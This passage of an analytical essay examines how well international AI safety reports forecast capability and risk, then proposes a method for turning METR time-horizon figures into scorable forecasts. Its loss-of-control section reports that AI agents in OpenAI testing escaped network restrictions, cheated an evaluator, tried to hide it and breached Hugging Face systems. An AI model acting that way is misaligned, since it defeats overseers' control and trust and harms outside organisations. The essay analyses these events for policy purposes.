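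Two months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, citing a leap in hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On the earlier trend, models would have reached this level of skill around November. A seven-month lead is a big surprise for an annual report, but hardly a break from earlier progress.

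Then in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* calls this the first known case of a model apparently carrying out an end-to-end cyberattack independently. The February statement that nobody had reported such an attack was true, but as a forecast for the year it would have been wrong within five months. The agents weren't working for criminals, and they mostly used techniques already known from human attacks. The incident is therefore better evidence of what AI can do than of how often attackers will use it.

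None of the three editions settled whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, which is probably what a minister most wants to know. Counting attacks doesn't answer the question either because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI or from better detection.

### Biological misuse

The wording on biological misuse changed more than the evidence did. In 2024, the few available studies gave no clear sign that AI helped people obtain dangerous pathogens more easily than the internet did. By January 2025, evaluators had preferred o1's written plans to those of specialists with doctorates 72% of the time. OpenAI had raised its rating of the risk from low to medium, but it had not tested whether the model helped novices. During 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would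 help novices.

A 5% chance of serious harm would fit both "no strong evidence" of a danger and "could not rule out" a danger. The first phrase applies when danger is unproven and the second when safety is unproven. Anthropic used the second standard in its decision on its Claude Opus 4 model. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but it could not rule out that further testing would find some. Requiring proof of safety is a sensible rule for deciding on safeguards, but a reader who compares the 2024 and 2026 phrases will overestimate how much the experts' view of the danger changed.

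Better evidence has been slow to arrive. One recent study found that AI without safeguards gave people substantial help with harmless stand-in tasks. Earlier studies, often with small samples, found little or no effect. Researchers can't test the real tasks because of national security laws, weapons treaties and the danger of publishing the results. The judgement that a risk "cannot be ruled out" could therefore remain accurate for years, whether the risk is large or tiny.

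The apparent absence of an attack so far is only slightly reassuring. If the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack had been 1%, the chance of none in the two and a half years since the first edition would be about 98%. At 10% a year, it would still be about 77%. The safeguards may also have prevented an attack.

### Loss of control

The first two editions said that existing systems could not escape human control and that experts disagreed about future ones. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group considered it a "low-likelihood" risk in 2024 and a "modest-likelihood" risk in 2025. The change may reflect new evidence, different experts or just a different choice of word.

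The 2025 edition also contains one of the few risk statements that could turn out to be wrong. Bengio wrote that AI was "unlikely" to develop the capabilities needed for loss of control in the next several years if progress was not extremely rapid, but that this was "impossible to rule out" if progress was extremely rapid. No outcome could contradict the second judgement, and scoring the first would require defining "extremely rapid" and "several years".

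The UN panel's July 2026 report also used weak wording. Rudaw quotes it as saying there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", but nobody can guarantee that of human employees either. The report's other finding, that evidence of such violations was accumulating, is more informative.

More evidence soon followed. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems without a person directing the individual steps. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident database,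 classes the event as actual harm, not just a hazard. Scientific American reported that the damage disclosed so far was limited.

The panel's September brief on the incident does not predict severe loss of control or give a probability or date for it, which leaves planners without a forecast. It also doesn't treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Both choices are correct, because stopping one group of agents tells us little about whether people could stop more capable ones.

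The brief is more useful as a check on early indicators. In its press release, Bengio, the panel's co-chair, says researchers had long warned of three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three came together in a real system that summer. This is good evidence that the early part of the feared sequence can happen outside a laboratory experiment, but it doesn't show how likely the later part is.

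Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which excludes an incident that people stopped. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a broader definition, under which control is already lost once people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down a system that acts by itself. Agents that escape their restrictions for days come much closer to that definition. If future reports adopt the panel's wording, they may record more loss of control even if nothing has got worse, just as broader definitions lowered some of the IPCC's risk thresholds.

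Critics also dispute the cause. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system did what its developer built it to do. They argue that harmful shortcuts are the logical result if a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They think the brief shifts blame from the company to the model.

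The panel partly agrees, and in its press release it calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". But it is more concerned that the way companies now train agents may give them their own goals, and that agents may then knowingly break safety rules. Both explanations could be true, and one incident can't show how much each contributed. The panel's concern will look stronger if similar behaviour keeps appearing at companies with good security, but the critics will have the better case if improved security makes it rare.

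Future reports could make this kind of warning easier to check by using a graded scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms. A panel could give the probability that an incident will reach level 3 by a certain date. People would still argue about which level an incident had reached, but far less than they argue about whether a warning that something "could" happen was correct.

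### Jobs and elections

The warnings about employment have mostly not come true so far. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the 2025 edition predicted a profound effect on jobs, particularly if AI agents became highly capable. It gave no threshold for "profound". A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. In July 2026, the UN panel still found it unclear whether productivity gains from AI would affect jobs, according to Le Poidevin.

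The 2024 edition had already cited lower employment and earnings among freelance writers, editors and proofreaders after ChatGPT appeared, so falling demand for writers is not a new indicator. Nearly two years later, there was still no visible effect on total employment.

The reports nevertheless became less reassuring about the future of work. The 2024 report said "many economists" expected new jobs to offset the losses, possibly completely, and called the idea of a dramatic collapse in demand for labour "relatively fringe". The 2026 summary says only that "some" economists expect the losses to be offset, while others argue that employment and wages could fall significantly. The employment figures so far don't justify this change, though faster progress in AI may.

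The warning about political manipulation became milder. The 2024 edition said that AI made it possible to spread disinformation "at an unprecedented scale", and that this could have serious implications for political processes. By 2026, experiments had shown that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing, but Bengio and colleagues described its real-world use for manipulation as "documented but not yet widespread".

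The 2024 edition's caveats have held up better than its headline claim. It noted little evidence about the effect of deepfakes on elections, and said that the main obstacle for propagandists might be distributing false content rather than producing it. A successful campaign can be hard to detect, so the evidence doesn't prove that AI has had no effect on voters. But an election official who prepared for large amounts of effective AI propaganda in 2024 was acting on a possibility that the report itself had described as poorly supported.

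### Did the revisions reveal a bias?

The wording on cyberattack and biological misuse became more worrying in both later editions. The revision test applies to successive estimates of the same quantity, but most of these statements describe the present, which keeps changing. If AI gets better at hacking every year, accurate descriptions of its hacking ability will become more alarming every year without any bias.

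A test for bias would require each edition to estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that an AI-run attack causes a national power cut before 2030. The same advances in reasoning and programming drove the revisions on both risks, so the two revisions should count as little more than one observation.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments may have to act before the evidence is good enough for experts to agree, a problem the January 2025 edition called the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait, a sudden leap in capability could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

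Bengio and colleagues gave slightly more weight in 2026 to the risk of acting too early. They warn that early action could entrench ineffective measures or even do harm, which is a stronger objection than their earlier one, that it might be "unnecessary". Their warning about waiting, that it can leave societies vulnerable, is milder than before. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put more emphasis on the risk of delay when it announced its July report. It warned that clear evidence may arrive only when it is "too late to act on it". The announcement doesn't mention the risk of acting on evidence that later turns out to be wrong.

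The 2026 edition gives examples of that downside. If developers stop AI systems from answering questions about hacking, they also hamper the people who defend networks. Restrictions on biological AI tools can obstruct medical research that uses the same abilities. In one survey, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. That could be a reason to act urgently, but many of those tools also help scientists design treatments.

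A consensus report can make the delay longer, because many experts have to accept new evidence and readers then have to wait for the next edition. The organisers have tried to shorten that wait. The first Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* by Bengio (2025), covered new developments in biological, cyber and oversight risks nine months after the full edition, but faster publication can't help when the evidence doesn't exist yet.

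The missing probabilities make the dilemma worse. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £1 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 1%. If a report says the loss "cannot be ruled out", the minister still doesn't know whether the chance is above 1%. Even a rough range from the experts would help.

Some measures don't require an agreed probability. The 2025 edition describes frameworks in which new evidence of risk triggers specific safeguards, so governments and companies can decide how to respond before they agree on how likely the danger is. Tucker and colleagues argue that companies' liability for harm they have already caused is enough reason to act, without relying on contested forecasts of catastrophe. The UN brief identifies problems with liability, including proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm to pay. Liability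 therefore works better for incidents like the Hugging Face breach than for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the company responsible.

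## Using the next AI safety report as a forecast

A minister reading the next AI safety report will want to know whether its forecasts are likely to be too low or too high. Even if the IPCC's climate reports were too cautious, that would not be enough to show that the AI reports will be too.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making this argument. It draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. Participants saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI, a body that would compare many independently built risk models and give governments one overall view. But Jackson and colleagues warn that governments with an interest in low risk estimates have been able to pressure the IPCC, and that its reports have understated the pace of climate change. They think an AI body "would face similar pressures", since developers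 want their systems to look safe.

### Does the climate record carry over?

The argument is that climate reports leaned towards caution, that pressure on their authors caused this, and that AI report authors face the same pressure.

The climate record only partly supports the claim that scientific assessments are too cautious. Scientists understated ozone loss, the decline of Arctic sea ice and, in 2001, sea level rise. But their temperature errors show no consistent direction, and most emissions scenarios since 2005 have been too high. Jackson and colleagues cite no study for their statement that the IPCC understated climate change "relative to the upper range of model projections". The wording is also odd, because an outcome near the top of a range is still within it.

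Political pressure is a less well-supported explanation. Omitted processes and literature deadlines lowered the 2007 sea-level range, but nobody has shown that governments pushed a published figure down. Pressure on the people writing the AI reports would also have to take a different form, because neither governments nor companies can veto a sentence in those reports.

Even someone who thinks each claim is 60% likely, given the ones before it, should give the whole argument only about a 22% chance of being sound, though its conclusion could still be true for other reasons. The AI reports' forecasts for software and mathematics were too low, which is better evidence that the reports are cautious about capability than anything the IPCC has published. It is only weak evidence about how they judge risk, because they gave almost no numbers for risk that could be checked.

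One lesson from climate science does carry over, which is to look for what a forecast leaves out. Jackson and colleagues explain that AI risk models can cover only a few of a huge number of scenarios, so adding up the results probably understates the total risk. They therefore suggest treating many current estimates as lower bounds, much as the IPCC could have treated its 2007 sea-level range. But these bounds aren't firm, because, as the same paper notes, ignoring how attackers, defenders and AI systems affect one another can make an estimate too high as well as too low.

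### How AI differs from the climate

Climate scientists can explain why temperature follows forcing, so they can correct a projection's inputs and test the physics separately. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because growth had shown no sign of slowing. These are good reasons to describe past growth as exponential, but they don't explain what would end the trend.

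*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, does suggest a cause. It estimates that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once developers are using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. The slowdown hadn't begun by then, but the forecast runs to the end of 2027.

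AI forecasts can also be checked much sooner, so writers who were too cautious can correct themselves in the next edition, and a lasting bias should be easier to remove. But the evidence goes out of date just as fast. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cite a study in which the 50% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. A report that used the January figure in August would have understated the time horizon by a factor of about three.

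AI companies often own the best evidence on AI, whereas climate scientists can download each other's satellite data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this limits an outside assessor. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

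METR also publishes time horizons only for publicly available models. A report based on published evidence will therefore tend to lag behind the best systems, even if nobody pressures its authors. The effect on its assessment of risk is less clear, because the unpublished evidence could include better safeguards as well as more dangerous abilities. METR found that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

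The wish for consensus may influence the International AI Safety Report less than it influences the IPCC. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that the AI report gathers evidence and identifies existing agreement but isn't a process for creating it. Bommasani joined the writing group for the 2026 edition, so he is well placed to judge but not neutral. He adds that the report's writers choose sources on their own judgement and may cite work that no journal has reviewed. This lets them use newer research than the IPCC can, but they risk relying on results that later turn out to be wrong.

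People also dispute how independent the authors are. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. Readers should be careful with the panel's judgements about those companies, but they can't tell from the ties alone which way to adjust a forecast. One donor may want a company's products to look safe, while another may have supported the company because it feared what AI could do.

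### How other forecasters have done

Other people have forecast the same kinds of progress, and their records are a better guide than the climate analogy.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and experts in particular fields. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. In the pilot study quoted in the 2026 AI report, generalists again gave fast progress a lower probability than specialists did. The tournament results are a modest reason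 to lean towards the specialists.

Surveys of AI researchers are harder to score. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined answers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That was 13 years sooner than the estimate from a similar survey a year earlier. But their combined answer for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116. The researchers probably don't have a firm forecast for either, since their answers to two such similar questions were 69 years apart.

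Trend extrapolation has done better over short periods, though the choice of trend matters. The seven-month trend gave 10 to 16 hours for November 2026, when METR measured 27. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a more successful forecast. In January 2026 she calculated that the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The November result was close to her central estimate, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

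But within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her end-of-year forecast to over 100 hours. She knew the estimate was very uncertain, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. By November, the revised forecast was almost four times too high. The error might be smaller if METR could measure longer tasks reliably, but her first forecast has been far more accurate.

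Other forecasters have also overestimated progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant horizons of 8 hours by then. The actual horizon was just over two hours.

Lifland and colleagues recently made the opposite mistake. They infer from METR's work at Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They now expect that in 2027 a company would probably rather keep the AIs that do its research than all its human researchers. If METR's estimate is right, their August forecast was much too cautious. But they based much of their revision on one assessment, as Cotra did in early 2026.

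By contrast, most of the State of AI Report's misses were events that happened later than predicted or not at all. For example, it predicted in 2023 that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. With half credit for partial hits, its predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on industry but only 38% each on investment and geopolitics. It gives no probabilities, so nobody can test its calibration. Many of the predicted events were unusual, so a success rate below 50% doesn't mean it did worse than chance.

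| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened | Too cautious |
| Experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Happened | Too cautious |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Even odds by 2047 that machines do every task better | Open | Unknown, but 13 years earlier than in 2022 |
| Seven-month trend | 10–16 hours by November 2026 | 27 hours | Too cautious |
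| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 27 hours in November | Slightly too cautious |
| Cotra, revised | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | 27 hours in November | Too bold so far |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | Happened, if METR is right | Too cautious |
| State of AI Report | 69 events, each within about a year | 33 right, 13 partly right | Mostly too early |

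Forecasts of measured ability have more often been too low than too high, which is a reason to lean slightly towards predicting faster progress on benchmarks. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because four of the eight rows depend on METR's work and people are more likely to write about a forecast when the result has just surprised them. Deals and government decisions take longer than people expect, so forecasts of them probably need the opposite correction.

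The six steps below turn a published figure into a forecast by doing more than adding a fixed correction. They use METR's November 2026 figure of 27 hours to estimate the 50% time horizon in December 2027.

### 1. Date the evidence

A forecast should start from the date of its evidence, not the date of the report. METR published its 27-hour figure on 20 November 2026, 13 months before December 2027. But METR plots its trend by model release date, and an evaluation normally takes at least one or two weeks. If the best model had come out two months before the results, the forecast would cover 15 months. At the fastest recent growth rate, the extra two months would raise the forecast for December 2027 by almost half.

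### 2. Find the original forecaster

Fox, a core writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, calls METR's chart a key reference for the report. If the next edition, a newspaper and a think tank all project similar time horizons, they may all be extending that chart, in which case a reader should count their projections as one forecast.

METR, the original source, also explains what the number means. Its human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, as a freelance contractor would be. An employee who already knows the software might need much less time. A model may also succeed every time on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

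### 3. Update the inputs

The next step is to replace old figures with the latest ones and recalculate:

Projected horizon = 27 hours × 2^(13 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Doublings in 13 months | Horizon in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, long-run trend | 1.86 | About 98 hours |
| 3.6 months, recent trend | 3.61 | About 330 hours |

In 40-hour weeks, this is about two and a half weeks of work on the slower trend and eight on the faster one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the long-run doubling time as 196 days, or about six and a half months, but rounds it to seven months. Using 196 days raises the slower trend's estimate from 98 hours to about 109.

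The figures 98 and 330 are projections that each assume a certain growth rate, and neither comes with a probability. Growth could be slower than the long-run trend or faster than the recent one, so the two figures aren't the ends of a likely range. The "50%" is the rate at which AI succeeds on tasks, not the chance that the forecast is right.

To get a probability, a reader has to make a judgement about the growth rate. Suppose an official needs to know whether AI will be able to do a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, by December 2027. The required doubling time is:

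13 ÷ log₂(170 ÷ 27) = 4.9 months

The question is now whether the horizon will double at least every 4.9 months on average. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of this should also give a 60% chance that the horizon reaches 170 hours. People can still disagree about the 60%, but they can check the doubling rate every few months.

### 4. List what the forecast leaves out

The projection covers a particular set of tasks and assumes steady growth. A reader should list the main factors it omits and note which way each would probably shift the result.

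| Omission | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Models that developers haven't released | Projection too low for the best existing systems |
| AI speeding up AI research | Projection too low |
| Shortages of chips, electricity or money | Projection too high |
| A deliberate pause or strict new regulation | Projection too high |
| Work with unclear goals or many people involved | Projection too high for ordinary jobs |

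For most employers, the difference between benchmarks and ordinary work is probably the largest. Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's own figure for research work inside the company, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. His 26.7 hours is close to METR's 27 only by coincidence. His ratio is uncertain, but it is a strong reason not to use METR's figure to plan staffing in an ordinary office.

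### 5. Widen the range

How far to widen the range depends on what the forecast is for. Someone forecasting METR's next published figure should allow for changes in its methods. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that had made recent models' 50% horizons too high. Correcting it lowered some of them by 20%. The correction had less effect on older models, so it also changed the apparent growth rate.

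A planner cares more about what AI can really do, which is more uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for the possible 2.3-fold error in the human times widens the range from 98–330 hours to about 43–760, or one to nineteen working weeks. The wider range still assumes that growth stays between the two trends. Allowing for a stall would lower the bottom end to today's level or below.

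A range this wide can still be useful if the reader knows which end to use for a given decision. Jackson and colleagues recommend cautious, upper-end estimates for enforcing a risk threshold, and accept lower-end ones for deciding which safeguards to work on first. A security agency protecting a power grid should therefore prepare for AI that can do tasks of nearly 760 hours, but a finance ministry shouldn't include the savings from such tasks in its budget.

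### 6. Set a trigger for revision

The experts at the workshop generally agreed that a risk model should be updated when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. Jackson and colleagues suggest updating it after events such as the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption.

By May 2027, when the UN panel's next annual report is due, time horizons would reach about 49 hours on the slower trend and about 86 on the faster one. A reader could decide now to lower the forecast if the best public model is below 49 hours and raise it if the model is above 86. Cotra's revision in early 2026 is a good reason not to react fully to one result. It would be safer to wait for a second model, preferably from another company, unless the first result is far outside the range.

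The forecast also needs a rule for cases where METR can't give a figure. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubted that METR could create enough long tasks to keep up with AI through 2026. She also suspected that time horizons may stop making sense for very long projects, because people can divide most of them into shorter pieces. Cancelling the forecast whenever METR can't give a figure would exclude the outcomes in which progress was fastest. A better rule would accept a statement such as "at least 170 hours", or name a second benchmark in advance.

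After all six steps, the forecast might read: "There is a 60% chance that, by 31 December 2027, METR will report a 50% time horizon of at least 170 hours for a public model. We will review this in May 2027." The 60% is only an example. Anyone can score a forecast in this form.

### Warnings without a number

Most statements about risk don't include a starting figure like 27 hours, but it can still help to break such a warning into stages and ask what has to happen at each one.

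Suppose an attack has four stages, and an AI system has a 30% chance of completing each. If the chances are independent, the attack has a 0.8% chance of succeeding. But if success at all four stages depends on the same ability, a system that can complete one can complete the others, and the chance is 30%. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models assume independence, even though a model that is good at writing malicious code is also likely to be good at avoiding detection. Readers who see a very small probability in a risk report should check whether it comes from multiplying the probabilities of several stages as if they were independent.

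They also recommend comparing several risk models, since no single one is reliable. Two models might put the yearly damage from AI-assisted crime at £50 million and £2 billion, but both rank faster software updates above staff training for preventing it. A minister could act on that ranking without knowing which total was right. The shared ranking is reassuring only if the models use different evidence.

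### What report writers could change

Report writers could save readers much of this work, most usefully by giving numerical probabilities for clearly defined events. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl quote an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made with 95–100% confidence, that AI will make cybercrime more effective by 2027. That assessment has a probability and a date, but it would be true if AI made one kind of cybercrime even slightly more effective. A better forecast might be "a 10–20% chance that, by the end of 2027, a government publicly blames a power cut of over an hour on an attack run mainly by AI".

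Writers who disagree on a probability could publish the spread of their private estimates. Bommasani points to the IPCC's likelihood scales and its published reviewer comments as ways to report uncertainty and dissent without forcing agreement. An AI report could print a line such as "22 of 30 writers gave this less than a 10% chance, and three gave it more than 50%", followed by the minority's reasons in their own words. Keeping the writers anonymous would protect them from lobbying and make it easier for them to give an unpopular answer.

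This would take time, and few specialists understand both AI and a field such as biology. Some people at the workshop wanted to test whether AI models could stand in for experts. That could make frequent updates practical, but Jackson and colleagues warn that the process would be circular, with AI systems helping to judge the danger of AI systems. It seems reasonable to use the models to spot gaps and inconsistencies, and to have people set the published probabilities until someone has checked the models' accuracy on this kind of question.

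Unlikely but severe cases need their own section, with a rough probability and a description of early signs. The separate line for rapid ice loss in the IPCC's 2021 report is a good model, although it lacked a probability. Writers should state whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central estimate or a worst case, since readers tend to treat any number as the most likely one. Where confidential evidence shaped a conclusion, they could copy METR, which listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

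Every new edition should also score the last one's forecasts. The State of AI Report has done this since 2019, keeping the original wording of its predictions and giving a reason for each verdict. But it grades itself, and can be generous with predictions that were only partly right. Of its ten predictions from 2025, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. That is a success rate of 20% if the partly right ones count as wrong, and 70% if they count as right. The AI safety reports should therefore have outsiders do the scoring, under rules published alongside the forecasts.
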